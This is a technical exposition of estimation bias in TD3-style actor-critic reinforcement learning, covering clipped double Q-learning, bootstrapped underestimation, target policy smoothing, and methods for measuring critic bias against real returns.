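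### How far too low the minimum is on average

Suppose each critic is right on average, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation $s$, and the two errors have correlation $r$. The average of the two scores is then unbiased, so the whole bias of the minimum comes from the penalty. The difference $Q_1 - Q_2$ has mean 0 and variance $2s^2(1-r)$. The absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, so

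$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|Q_1 - Q_2|}{2}\right] = \frac{1}{2}\cdot s\sqrt{2(1-r)}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = s\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{\pi}}.$$

When the critics are independent, $r = 0$ and the minimum is too low by $s/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average, or about $0.56s$. At $r = 0.9$, the shortfall is $0.18s$. If the two critics are identical, there is no shortfall, but the second critic has no effect.

The assumption that each critic is right on average cannot hold for an actor-critic method that overestimates. Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues (2021), in *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make this objection to earlier analyses, which assumed independent errors with mean zero. Independence fails too, because TD3's critics share a buffer and targets. If both critics are too high by $\mu$ on average, the bias of the minimum is

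$$\mu - s\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{\pi}}.$$

The minimum then underestimates only if the spread $s$ exceeds about $1.8\mu$ for independent critics, or $5.6\mu$ for critics with correlation $r = 0.9$, where $\mu$ is the shared error. Saglam and colleagues argue that $s$ grows as exploration brings in more varied rewards, and that this turns early overestimation into underestimation later in training.

The analysis in *Hybrid TD3* (Tran, Canh and colleagues, 2026) still relies on independence. The paper adapts TD3 to robot arms that switch a suction gripper on or off while also setting joint velocities. Its target takes the lower critic value for each suction choice and averages the two results, weighted by the actor's probability of making each choice. The paper derives a bias of $\mu - s/\sqrt{\pi}$ for this target and ranks this bias as the lowest among five algorithms. Lowest here means most negative,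 so the target ranked lowest has the strongest underestimation, not necessarily the best accuracy.

In Tran and colleagues' ranking, only the first place holds across the settings they analyse. One of the other methods averages the lowest 120 of 125 value estimates, and they put its bias at $-0.088s$ when $\mu$ is 0. Another takes the higher of two clipped targets, and by their formula its bias is always about $-0.098s$ or lower, yet they rank it above the averaging method. They call independent errors an idealization and leave correlated errors to future work. The biases they measured in training also do not match the ranking, and they attribute this to the randomness of some of the actors.

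### What bootstrapping adds

A shortfall of $0.56s$ sounds small, but the minimum enters every target. Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan (2024), in *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic*, show that for a fixed policy, the critics' error obeys a recursion of the same form as the Bellman equation, with the critics' disagreement in the place of the reward. If the critics fit their targets exactly on average, applying the recursion repeatedly to TD3's two critics gives

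$$Q^\pi(s_0,a_0) - \mu_Q(s_0,a_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, \sigma_Q(s_k, a_k)\right].$$

The left-hand side is the amount by which the average of the two critics is too low. It equals the discounted sum of all later half-distances, whatever the distribution of the errors. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a half-distance of 0.1 at every later step makes the average 9.9 too low.

Combining this with the expected half-distance gives the total shortfall $u$ when the disagreement is equally large in every state:

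$$u = \gamma\left(u + s\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{\pi}}\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, s\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{\pi}}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99, so the shortfall is about $56s$ for independent critics and $18s$ at $r = 0.9$. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, so the true value is 100, and the critics' errors have a standard deviation of 1. Independent critics would settle at about 44, and critics with a correlation of 0.9 at about 82. The shortfall is proportional to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ as well as to $s$, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ that factor is only 9.

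The assumption that the disagreement persists in every state is strong, because training both critics on the same target brings their estimates closer together for actions in the buffer. The formula is best read as showing that small disagreements add up if something keeps renewing them.

### The five actions again

The calculation so far leaves out selection. The actor chooses actions because the first critic scores them highly, so the first critic's errors on those actions are not typical.

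In the first section's example, five actions are all worth 0 and the critics' errors are independent and standard normal. The first critic's highest score averages 1.16, which is the bias of a single critic, and the second critic's score for that action averages 0, which is the bias of double estimation. The lower of these two scores equals their sum minus the higher one. The higher one is the largest of six independent standard normal values, which averages 1.27, so the lower one averages $1.16 + 0 - 1.27 \approx -0.10$.

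The minimum underestimates by only 0.10 here, compared with 0.56 without selection. This is because the first critic's winning score is usually the higher of the two, so the minimum is usually the second critic's score. The underestimate is 0.28 with two actions and about 0.05 with ten.

In an actual learning run, double estimation may not reach 0. In *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran Q-learning and double Q-learning on a problem with one state in which every action is truly worth 0. Q-learning's estimates ended above 0 and double Q-learning's ended below it, and both errors grew with the number of actions. One likely reason for the underestimate is that the agent mostly repeats actions that look good, so it collects little data to correct estimates that are too low.

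Correlation between the critics' errors changes the five-action result much more than the number of actions does. If the second critic tends to share the first critic's errors, it also tends to overestimate the action chosen using the first critic. The table gives the average bias of the minimum for errors with standard deviation 1, first for a single target and then after bootstrapping with $\gamma = 0.99$.

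| Correlation of the critics' errors | No selection, one target | No selection, bootstrapped | Best of five, one target | Best of five, bootstrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.56 | −56 | −0.10 | −10 |
| 0.5 | −0.40 | −39 | +0.43 | +43 |
| 0.9 | −0.18 | −18 | +0.92 | +91 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1.16 | +115 |

Without selection, the minimum of the two critics does not overestimate on average. When the actor takes the maximum over five actions, the minimum overestimates once the correlation between the critics' errors exceeds roughly 0.1, and at a correlation of 0.9 it removes only about a fifth of a single critic's bias. TD3's actor moves gradually up the first critic's slope, which probably selects less strongly than that maximum, so TD3 should fall somewhere between the two cases. Whether it overestimates or underestimates depends on how strongly the actor selects and how correlated the critics'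 errors are.

### What the convergence proof covers

Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that clipped double Q-learning converges to the correct values, which seems to rule out a lasting bias. Their proof concerns a simpler algorithm. It has a finite number of states and actions, and it stores every value as a separate entry in one of two tables, $Q^A$ and $Q^B$. Table A picks the next action $a^*$, and both tables move towards the same target:

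$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(Q^A(s',a^*),\, Q^B(s',a^*)\big).$$

The proof writes this target as the ordinary Q-learning target plus a correction, $c = \gamma\min(Q^A, Q^B) - \gamma Q^A$, which is zero or negative. Ordinary Q-learning converges under standard conditions, so it is enough to show that $c$ shrinks to zero. Subtracting one table's update from the other's cancels the target:

$$Q^B_{\text{new}} - Q^A_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\big(Q^B - Q^A\big).$$

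Each update multiplies the difference between the two tables' values by $1 - \alpha$. If the tables hold 52 and 47 for some action and the learning rate is 0.1, the difference falls from 5 to 4.5, then to 4.05, and drops below 0.05 after 44 updates. This happens even if the target is completely wrong, because both tables move towards the same number.

Once the two tables agree, the minimum has no effect, and the algorithm is ordinary Q-learning. The theorem thus shows that clipping does no harm in the long run, when its effect has faded. It does not show that clipping reduces overestimation before the tables agree, or limit how far the estimates may fall below the true values during that time.

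The theorem's conditions also exclude TD3's setting. Every pair of state and action must occur infinitely often, which is impossible when actions are continuous. The learning rates must shrink over time in a particular way, while TD3 keeps its rate fixed. Most importantly, a table entry changes only when the algorithm updates it, but one update to a neural network changes its output for many states and actions. Two networks that agree on the recorded actions can still disagree on a new action the actor proposes, and the target uses such actions.

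Nauman and colleagues conclude that, with neural networks, the error of a pessimistic critic can reach zero only if the critics agree everywhere or the algorithm reduces $\beta$ to zero over time. TD3 keeps $\beta$ at 1. In their experiments on two standard sets of simulated robot tasks, the critics' disagreement never fell to zero. They point out that once the average of the critics is too low, subtracting a penalty can only increase the error. Their algorithm therefore adjusts $\beta$ during training, using a small set of transitions that the critics never train on.

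### Are low estimates harmless?

Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimation less harmful than overestimation because the actor favors overestimated actions, whose values then enter the targets for earlier states, and avoids underestimated ones. Suppose a state offers two actions worth 10 and 8. If the critic scores the second action 13, the actor picks it, and the 13 enters the targets. If the critic scores it 5 instead, the actor picks the first action, and the 5 does not enter the targets.

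This holds for errors on actions the actor rejects. But TD3 takes the minimum of the two critics at the action the target actor has chosen, so the underestimate enters the target directly. The calculation that led to $56s$ describes this underestimate passing from state to state.

The shortfall also grows with the critics' disagreement. Suppose two next states are both worth 10, but the critics' errors have a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 4 in the second. If the critics are independent, the minimum averages 9.44 in the first state and 7.74 in the second. An action that leads to the second state then looks worse than one that leads to the first, even if it earns 1.5 more reward. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this preference an advantage because it steers the actor towards states whose values the critics estimate well, which makes its updates safer. This preference also steers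 the actor away from good states that the agent has rarely visited.

Underestimation also lasts longer than overestimation. Experience can correct an overestimated action because the actor takes it, but if the critic scores the best action too low, the actor avoids it and the critic gets no new data about it.

Ciosek and colleagues call a version of this problem pessimistic underexploration. They argue that a policy maximizing a lower bound concentrates around the bound's highest point, and if that peak is false, the agent stops trying the actions that would reveal the mistake. The argument fits SAC best, because SAC's learned spread of actions can narrow. TD3's fixed exploration noise cannot narrow, but it only reaches actions near the actor's choice. The direct evidence is thin. Ciosek and colleagues plotted the critic at six states for a SAC agent learning to control the simulated Ant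 robot, and pointed to one state that showed the pattern.

Ciosek and colleagues keep the pessimism in training and use an optimistic estimate only to choose which actions to try in the environment. Their critic's target still uses the minimum, and their tuned setting for the actor subtracts 3.65 standard deviations from the critics' mean, more than TD3 or SAC does, although their search did not allow values below 1. Their objection is therefore mainly to pessimistic exploration, and it is compatible with pessimistic targets.

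### A value that stays too low

A stronger objection is that underestimation can keep learning stuck at a wrong solution. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states. In the first state, the agent can stay and earn 1.1 per step, or leave with a reward of 1. In the second state, every action earns 1 per step and keeps the agent there. With $\gamma = 0.99$, staying forever is worth 110 and leaving is worth 100, so the agent should stay.

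At each round of updates, every estimate gets a fresh random error between −1 and 1. Double Q-learning then has three fixed points, meaning values for the first state that an average update leaves unchanged:

| Value of the first state | How often the agent stays |
|---|---|
| 100.16 | 62% |
| 101.16 | 93% |
| 110 | 100% |

At the lowest fixed point, the estimate for the first state is 100.16. The estimated value of staying is then $1.1 + 0.99 \times 100.16 = 100.26$, and the value of leaving is 100. The errors are larger than that difference, so the agent leaves 38% of the time, and the average of the two outcomes is again 100.16. On average, an estimate that starts below 101.16 moves to 100.16, and one that starts above it moves to 110. Random errors can push a low estimate over the threshold, which is why Ren and colleagues compare these points to saddle points in optimization, where progress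 can stall temporarily.

The estimate of 100.16 is also exactly right for an agent that stays 62% of the time, and is too low only compared with what the best policy would earn. Checking the critic against the agent's own returns would therefore show no bias, although the agent earns almost 10 less than it could.

This example uses double Q-learning without the minimum. For the clipped form, Ren and colleagues slightly modify the problem and find three fixed points, at 100.49, 101.83 and 101.92. At the lowest, the agent takes the better action 83% of the time, and at the other two it does so almost always. The clipped rule can therefore also have several fixed points, although here they are much closer together.

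With the clipped rule, the original example has only one fixed point, at about 83.5, where the agent stays 61% of the time. The correct solution, always staying, is no longer a fixed point. This follows from a proof by Ren and colleagues that any such fixed point is the optimal value of a problem whose rewards are altered by the average error of a single update. For an agent that always stays, taking the minimum lowers the reward by the full 1/3 per step for these errors, from 1.1 to 0.77. In the second state, selecting between two equally good actions raises the first critic's score, so the reduction is only 1/6 and the reward falls from 1 to 0.83. Staying is therefore no longer the better choice in the altered problem.

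Ordinary Q-learning fails in a similar way, but by overestimating. Its single estimate inflates the value of the second state, which has two actions of equal value. Its estimate for the first state settles at about 133.5, and the agent stays 60% of the time. The two methods' estimates end 50 apart, one far too high and the other far too low, yet their choices are almost equally bad. As with the overestimation in the first section, the agent is misled because the bias differs between the two states.

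This result depends on the errors being large compared with the difference in reward. If they ranged between −0.5 and 0.5, always staying would again be a fixed point of the clipped rule. Correlated errors would also make taking the minimum less harmful, while moving the rule closer to ordinary Q-learning.

Value errors do less harm in other problems. Ren and colleagues also generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions each. Q-learning's value estimates were 33.15 too high on average and double Q-learning's were 16.36 too low, but the policies they learned fell short of the best possible return by only 0.73 and 0.68. In these problems almost every state leads to many others, so many policies are nearly optimal and a wrong choice reduces the return only slightly. Ren and colleagues expect value errors to matter more in tasks with separate branches, where one wrong choice cuts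 the agent off from the better outcome.

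## What averaging over noisy actions does to a peak in the critic

Taking the lower of two estimates helps only where the critics disagree. Target policy smoothing, the noise TD3 adds to the next action, helps where an error covers only a narrow range of actions, even if both critics share it. Over many updates, the critic trains towards an average of the target critic's scores around the target actor's choice:

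$$\bar Q(s',a) = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\,Q_{\theta'}(s',\, a+\epsilon)\,\big], \qquad a = \pi_{\phi'}(s').$$

The calculations below use normal noise with TD3's standard deviation of 0.2. Unless stated otherwise, they ignore the limits on the action and the clipping of the noise to ±0.5, which lowers the noise variance by only about 2%.

### Why values at peaks fall

If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion approximates the critic near $a$:

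$$Q(a+\epsilon) \approx Q(a) + \sum_i \epsilon_i \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \epsilon_i \epsilon_j \frac{\partial^2 Q}{\partial a_i \partial a_j}.$$

The noise averages to zero, so the slope term disappears. The components of the noise are independent, so the terms with $i \neq j$ disappear too, and each remaining $\epsilon_i^2$ averages $\sigma^2$. This gives

$$\bar Q(a) \approx Q(a) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 Q}{\partial a_i^2}.$$

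Where the critic's value changes linearly with the action, the higher scores on one side cancel the lower scores on the other, so averaging over noisy actions leaves the value unchanged. At a peak the second derivatives are negative, so the average is lower than the original value, while in a hollow it is higher. Because the actor's updates move its actions towards peaks, smoothing should usually lower the target.

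In *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026), Lee, Kwak and colleagues found that critics trained without their added constraints curved downwards in every action direction, as they would at a clean peak, in only 14% to 47% of the states the agent visited. In the other states, the sum in the formula can still be negative, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

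### A narrow peak and a broad one

Suppose the target critic has a false peak of height $h$ and width $w$, shaped like a bell curve and centred on the target actor's choice. Averaging a bell curve over normal noise gives another bell curve, which is wider and lower. Its height is

$$h \cdot \frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

A peak of height 10 and width 0.05 shrinks to about 2.4, while a peak of height 10 and width 0.5 keeps about 9.3. The second-order formula gives a close estimate of 9.2 for the broad peak, but it gives −70 for the narrow one, because the noise is four times as wide as the peak and the expansion no longer applies.

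Averaging lowers the narrow peak but also spreads it over a width of about 0.21. At an action 0.2 from the centre, the false peak added almost nothing before averaging and adds 1.5 afterwards. Smoothing therefore helps when the target actor's action is on a narrow false peak and does slight harm when it is beside one.

With several action dimensions, averaging shrinks the peak's height by the same factor once for each dimension in which the peak is narrow. The table shows the height left after averaging for a peak that starts at height 10 and has the same width in every dimension. The simulated Hopper has 3 action dimensions, HalfCheetah has 6 and Humanoid has 17.

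| Width of the peak | 1 dimension | 3 dimensions | 6 dimensions | 17 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.4 | 0.14 | 0.002 | about 0 |
| 0.2 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 9.3 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |

On Humanoid, even a peak of width 0.5, a quarter of the usual action range from −1 to 1, loses most of its height. But a peak that is narrow in one dimension and flat in the other sixteen keeps a height of 2.4.

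In *Band-limited Soft Actor Critic Model* (2020), Campo, Chen and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of frequencies. Any critic is a sum of slow and fast ripples across the action range, and averaging over normal noise mostly removes the fast ones. They put the cutoff at a wavelength of about four standard deviations, which is 0.8 for TD3's noise. A ripple of that wavelength keeps 29% of its height, compared with 4% for a wavelength of 0.5 and 82% for a wavelength of 2.

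An error that is broad and shared by both critics therefore passes into TD3's target almost unchanged. If both critics overestimate by 10 across half the action range, taking the minimum removes none of the error, and averaging over the noise removes little because the error has little curvature. Extrapolation into a region that the buffer hardly covers could produce such an error, since both critics train on the same data.

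### Real optima lose value too

Averaging lowers a correct peak just as it lowers a false one. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (Na and Lee, 2026) uses a toy task with a single state, in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for any action in a narrow interval around 0.5 and 0 for any other action. Suppose the interval extends 0.05 on each side and the task never ends. An actor that always picks 0.5 earns 100 in discounted reward with $\gamma = 0.99$. With TD3's noise, the action lands inside the interval only 20% of the time, so a critic that fits its smoothed targets perfectly estimates the value of that action as about 21.

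Gentler peaks also lose value, because the loss recurs at every step. If the reward is $-a^2$ in every state and the actor always picks the best action, 0, the true value is 0. The noise lowers the reward by 0.04 per later step on average, and these reductions add up to about 4. With six action dimensions and a reward of minus the sum of squares, they add up to about 24.

If the best action lies at the edge of the allowed range, the noise can only move it down the slope, so the critic's average value falls by about 0.08 times the slope. On a slope in the middle of the range, the average would not change.

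This underestimation is separate from the one the minimum causes, which disappears when the critics agree. Smoothing lowers the value of a peak even if both critics are exactly right. The two effects interact because TD3 takes the minimum separately for each noisy action. Suppose two noisy actions are equally likely, the first critic scores them 12 and 8, and the second scores them 8 and 12. Each critic averages 10, but the minimum is 8 for both actions.

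### The value of a noisy policy

The smoothed target underestimates the value of an actor that acts without noise, but it is correct for an actor whose later actions vary by 0.2. Fujimoto and colleagues compare this with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning named after the data it uses (state, action, reward, state, action). SARSA's target uses the next action the agent actually takes, including exploratory mistakes, so its estimates account for those mistakes. A variant, Expected SARSA, averages over the next actions the policy might take. TD3's target noise approximates such an average, but its size is set separately from that of the exploration noise. At TD3's usual settings the target noise is twice as large, so the critic evaluates a noisier policy than the one that collects the data.

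Fujimoto and colleagues note that policies based on SARSA's estimates tend to be safer, because they favour actions that still work after a small disturbance. Suppose that in a state beside a ledge, an action $a$ earns a reward of $a$ up to 0.8 and −5 above that, and the episode then ends. The best action is 0.8, but smoothing noise around it sends half the draws over the ledge, so the average reward is about −2.2. If an earlier state offers a choice between this state and a safe one worth 0.5, the unsmoothed targets give the ledge the higher value and the smoothed targets give it to the safe state. Choosing the safe state benefits a robot with unreliable motors, but a robot that can hit 0.8 every time loses 0.3 by it.

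Smoothing doesn't change the critic's scores for actions in the ledge state itself, because those scores depend on the recorded reward and the noise enters only at the next state. The actor therefore still moves to 0.8. Smoothing discourages TD3 from entering risky states, but does much less to discourage risky actions once it is in them.

Na and Lee make the idea exact. They write the noise into the Bellman equation,

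$$Q_\sigma(s,a) = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q_\sigma(s', \pi(s') + \sigma w)\,\big], \qquad w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

and prove that it has a unique solution. That solution is generally different from the ordinary Q-function averaged over noise, because the noise affects every later step. For rewards and state transitions that change smoothly with the action, they bound the gap between $Q_\sigma$ and the ordinary Q-function by a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{m}/(1-\gamma)$, where $m$ is the number of action dimensions. The bound covers the worst case and does not apply to the toy task, where the reward jumps.

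Their algorithm, Soft DDPG, also smooths the actor's update. On standard robot tasks it did much worse than DDPG on HalfCheetah (189 against 4,276) and Humanoid (438 against 2,496), and better on Ant (3,742 against 1,704). They say weaker results on such tasks are unsurprising because smoothing introduces bias. When they replaced the rewards with coarse steps, Soft DDPG won on six of seven tasks. Because the actor's update changed too, these results don't isolate the effect of the noise in the target.

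### The actor climbs the unsmoothed critic

TD3 adds noise to the action in the target but not in the actor's update, which follows the slope of the first critic at exactly $\pi_\phi(s)$. Later algorithms do the same, including *TT-DAC-PS* (2026), which learns to execute financial trades.

In the first section's example, an actor that starts at 0.7 therefore still climbs the narrow false bump near 0.8. Smoothing changes the targets for earlier states. Once the target networks catch up, those targets use a value of about 0.3 for this state instead of 1.37, allowing for the upper limit on the action. This is still an overestimate, since the true value is −0.63.

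Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies*, published at about the same time as TD3, smooth the function that the actor climbs. They define

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \int \mathcal{N}(\tilde a \mid a, \Sigma(s))\; Q(s,\tilde a)\, d\tilde a,$$

the expected return when the agent draws its first action from a normal distribution centred on $a$ with covariance $\Sigma$. They show that $\tilde Q$ satisfies its own Bellman equation, so a network can learn it directly from recorded transitions. The actor in their algorithm, Smoothie, follows the slope of that network. In the ledge example such an actor would back away from 0.8, and with TD3's limited noise it would settle at 0.3, the closest point from which the noise cannot carry it over. *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics*, a 2025 tutorial, describes a simpler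 version that averages an existing critic over noisy actions only when computing the actor's update.

Nachum and colleagues also prove that

$$\frac{\partial \tilde Q}{\partial \Sigma} = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 \tilde Q}{\partial a^2}.$$

This is the exact form of the expansion above. As the noise variance grows, the smoothed value at a peak falls at a rate equal to half its current curvature, and the curvature shrinks as the peak flattens. The narrow peak of height 10 therefore falls very fast at first and then slows, ending at 2.4 rather than −70. Smoothie uses this identity to learn its noise level, which grows where the smoothed critic curves upwards and shrinks near a peak.

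In the toy task used to test Smoothie, the reward has two peaks and the policy starts on the lower one. DDPG stays there, while Smoothie moves to the higher peak because the smoothed function slopes towards it. On simulated robots, Smoothie matched or beat DDPG on every task and got twice DDPG's average reward on Hopper. Smoothie's penalty on large policy changes helped on the harder tasks.

Smoothing the critic can also lead the actor towards an error. In the bump example, an actor that starts at 0.3 and follows the slope of the unsmoothed critic reaches 0, the correct action. Averaging more than doubles the bump's width, and any actor that starts above about 0.26, rather than 0.52, now climbs to a false peak near 0.7. The slope that leads Smoothie to a distant reward would also lead it to a distant error if the error were tall or broad enough to survive the averaging.

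Two real peaks can also merge. If two peaks of height 10 and width 0.05 are at −0.15 and 0.15, averaging over the noise leaves a single peak at 0, where the value without noise is only about 0.2. Campo and colleagues report a similar effect in their recommendation systems, where SAC sometimes settled on low-value products between groups of high-value ones.

Campo and colleagues propose matching the detail in the critic to the detail the actor can use. SAC's actor already averages over its own spread of actions, so it cannot follow very fine features that the critic can still learn. They filter the target critic by combining its scores at several shifted actions, and tie the filter's cutoff to the actor's current spread. Mean returns rose on all five simulated robot tasks, though they call the result neutral on two. They then added reward noise that was similar for similar actions, which random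 sampling does not easily average out. With SAC's entropy weight fixed, the filter lowered HalfCheetah's return by 97 without this noise and raised it by 233 with it. Returns rose on all five tasks under noise, but most gains were small compared with the variation between runs.

### Does smoothing flatten the critic itself?

Fujimoto and colleagues present smoothing as a way to make similar actions have similar values. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give this a formal argument. They start with ordinary regression, where a network $f$ learns to predict $y$ from an input $x$. If noise $\xi$ with variance $\sigma^2$ perturbs the input, the average loss is approximately

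$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(y - f(x+\xi))^2\big] \approx (y-f(x))^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_i \left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 - (y - f(x))\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\right].$$

Citing earlier work, they drop the second-derivative term for small noise, which leaves a penalty on steep slopes. By analogy, they conclude that target policy smoothing adds a penalty of $\sigma^2\|\nabla_a Q_{\theta'}\|^2$ to the critic's loss. The noise acts on the target network, but they argue that the trained critic becomes just as smooth because the two networks follow each other.

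The analogy has a gap. In regression, the noise enters the network that is being trained, so training can reduce the penalty by flattening it. In TD3, the noise enters the target $y$. Splitting the critic's average loss into two parts shows the difference:

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[(y_\epsilon - Q_\theta(s,a))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[y_\epsilon] - Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y_\epsilon), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(y_\epsilon) \approx \gamma^2\sigma^2\,\|\nabla_a Q_{\theta'}\|^2.$$

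The slope penalty appears as the variance of the target. It depends only on the target network's weights, which the update treats as constants, so it makes individual targets noisier but doesn't change the average gradient. Where the target critic's slope is 5, one draw of the noise typically shifts the target by about 1. On average, the critic learns only from the first term, the local average at the next state.

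Na and Lee's analysis supports this. Their bound on how steeply $Q_\sigma$ can change with the action depends on the reward, the state transitions and the discount factor but not on $\sigma$, so more noise does not tighten it. They did find a more regular critic in their one-state task, but every action there leads to the same next state, so noise in the target should shift all scores equally. The improvement probably came from steadier targets or from the different data their actor collected.

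Blondé and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert from recorded examples, with a second network learning the reward. Even with target smoothing, training was unstable until they also penalized steep slopes in the learned reward. Learning the reward adds a source of instability absent from TD3's standard tasks, where the reward function is fixed.

Liu, Guo and Gill directly examined how smoothing affects training in *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The task was to control the orientation of a simulated spacecraft that had captured a piece of debris. They trained four versions of an actor-critic algorithm, two of which differed only in target policy smoothing, and plotted the critic's loss as its weights moved along the two directions in which they had varied most. The loss surface had a sharp, narrow peak without smoothing and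 was rounded and blunt with it.

These plots show curvature over the critic's weights, while the argument for smoothing is about curvature over actions. A flatter loss surface should make the critic easier to train, but it does not show that false peaks over actions have shrunk. It also did not help the controller, since all four versions failed to stabilize the spacecraft, with control torques stuck near their limits. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the actor's loss surface, which stayed steep in one direction and nearly flat in the other with or without smoothing.

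Flattening the critic over actions could also make the best action more sensitive to small changes in the state. Lee and colleagues show that this sensitivity is at most $M/\mu$, where $M$ measures how quickly the critic's action slope changes with the state and $\mu$ is the curvature at the peak. If a regularizer halves the curvature without changing $M$, the best action can move twice as far for the same change in state, and a robot's movements may become jerky. Their method therefore limits $M$ while preserving the curvature. TD3's smoothing probably avoids most of this problem, because it averages the values that enter the targets and leaves the critic's shape in the current state largely unchanged.

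## Measurements of critic estimates against real returns

The lower of two critics' estimates can be too high or too low, depending on how strongly the actor favors actions with high estimates and how similar the critics' errors are. Researchers don't know either of these before a real training run, but they can measure the error in a particular run by letting the policy act and comparing the discounted sum of the rewards it collects with the critic's predictions.

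### How researchers measure bias

The measurement starts from a set of states $s_1, \dots, s_N$ and records the critic's estimate for the action the actor picks in each. The researchers then place the simulated robot in each state, run the current policy and add up the discounted rewards. The bias is the average difference,

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,Q_\theta\big(s_i,\pi_\phi(s_i)\big) - \sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\, r_{i,t}\right],$$

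where $r_{i,t}$ is the reward $t$ steps after the start from $s_i$. A positive result is overestimation bias and a negative one is underestimation bias.

The critic's training loss cannot replace this measurement, because it compares the estimate with a bootstrapped target that may contain the same error. Two critics can fit their targets on average while their estimates stay far below the real returns, if they keep disagreeing, because the target uses the lower of two estimates.

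The choice of states matters because critics are more accurate where they have data. A replay buffer contains many states that only older versions of the actor visited, and the current actor may choose actions there that no policy has tried, so the critic has to extrapolate. Fujimoto and colleagues started their rollouts from buffer states. In *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods*, Saglam, Duran and colleagues (2021) used 1,000 randomly initialized episodes, which keeps the measured states closer to those the current policy visits.

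Time limits can make a correct critic appear to overestimate returns. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, an episode stops after 1,000 steps, and $\gamma = 0.99$. TD3's critic treats the time limit as an interruption, so its correct estimate is 100 in every state. With 100 steps left, the measured return is only 63, so the correct estimate looks 37 too high. The false overestimate averages 9.9 over all states in the episode. Restarting the simulator from each state and running it for 1,000 steps removes this problem, because rewards more than 1,000 steps away have almost no weight.

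Averaging over more rollouts reduces the noise in the measured critic error. If discounted returns vary between starting states with a standard deviation of 100, an average over 1,000 rollouts has a standard error of about 3, while a single rollout is typically off by about 100. Comparing the critic's estimates with returns from the same states reduces the noise further, because states with high returns tend to have high estimates too. In *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, Özalp (2026) measured the error during single test episodes, one every 1,000 training steps, and smoothed the curves over time.

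The policy in the rollouts should also match the one the critic evaluates. TD3's critic estimates the value of an actor with smoothing noise on its later actions, but researchers usually test the actor without noise. Part of any measured underestimation may therefore come from the smoothing rather than from taking the minimum of two critics. SAC's critic includes the entropy bonus, which rewards the actor for varied actions. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) defines the true value as discounted reward alone. By that definition, with a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus averaging 0.1 per step makes a perfectly accurate SAC critic look 9.9 too high.

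Even a critic that fits its targets exactly can misestimate returns, because those targets come from older networks. TD3's target networks lag the trained ones by about 400 critic updates on average. If the policy improves steadily, with its reward per step rising from 0 to 4 and its true value from 0 to 400 over a million steps, the value rises by 0.16 during the lag. Bootstrapping multiplies this by $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 99$, so the critic's estimates are about 16 too low. If the policy is getting worse, the lag makes them too high.

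Errors of opposite sign can also cancel in the average. A critic whose estimates are 20 too high in half the states and 20 too low in the other half has no measured bias, but it can still lead the agent towards the wrong states. The formula covers only the actions the actor chose, so it does not show whether the critic undervalues a better action that the actor avoids.

### What the 2018 measurements found

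Fujimoto and colleagues compared critic estimates with real returns on Hopper and on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, over a million training steps. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and estimated the true value from 1,000 episodes that followed the current policy. DDPG clearly overestimated the true values on both robots. DDQN-AC and, to a lesser degree, DQ-AC also overestimated them. These were the two double Q-learning variants they tried before using the minimum of two critics' estimates.

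Clipped double Q-learning reduced the overestimation much more than DQ-AC did, which supports replacing DQ-AC's crossed critics with the minimum of the two critics' estimates. The measurements do not show how far the estimates can fall below the returns on other tasks. They cover only two robots, and later measurements found that the size of the bias varies widely between tasks.

The most informative result is still the Hopper control experiment from the first section, in which fast-moving targets made the estimates diverge only when the policy was learning from the critic. The experiment compared three widely spaced values of $\tau$. With $\tau = 1$ there is effectively no target network. With $\tau = 0.1$ the target network moves halfway to a changed network in about 7 updates, and with $\tau = 0.01$ it takes about 69.

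The contrast could also arise because a learning policy changes which states enter the buffer. The experiment does not separate this effect from the actor's selection of overestimated actions.

These runs varied the target networks, not the number of critics. They show why an actor makes critic errors dangerous, but they don't test whether taking the minimum of two critics prevents the divergence.

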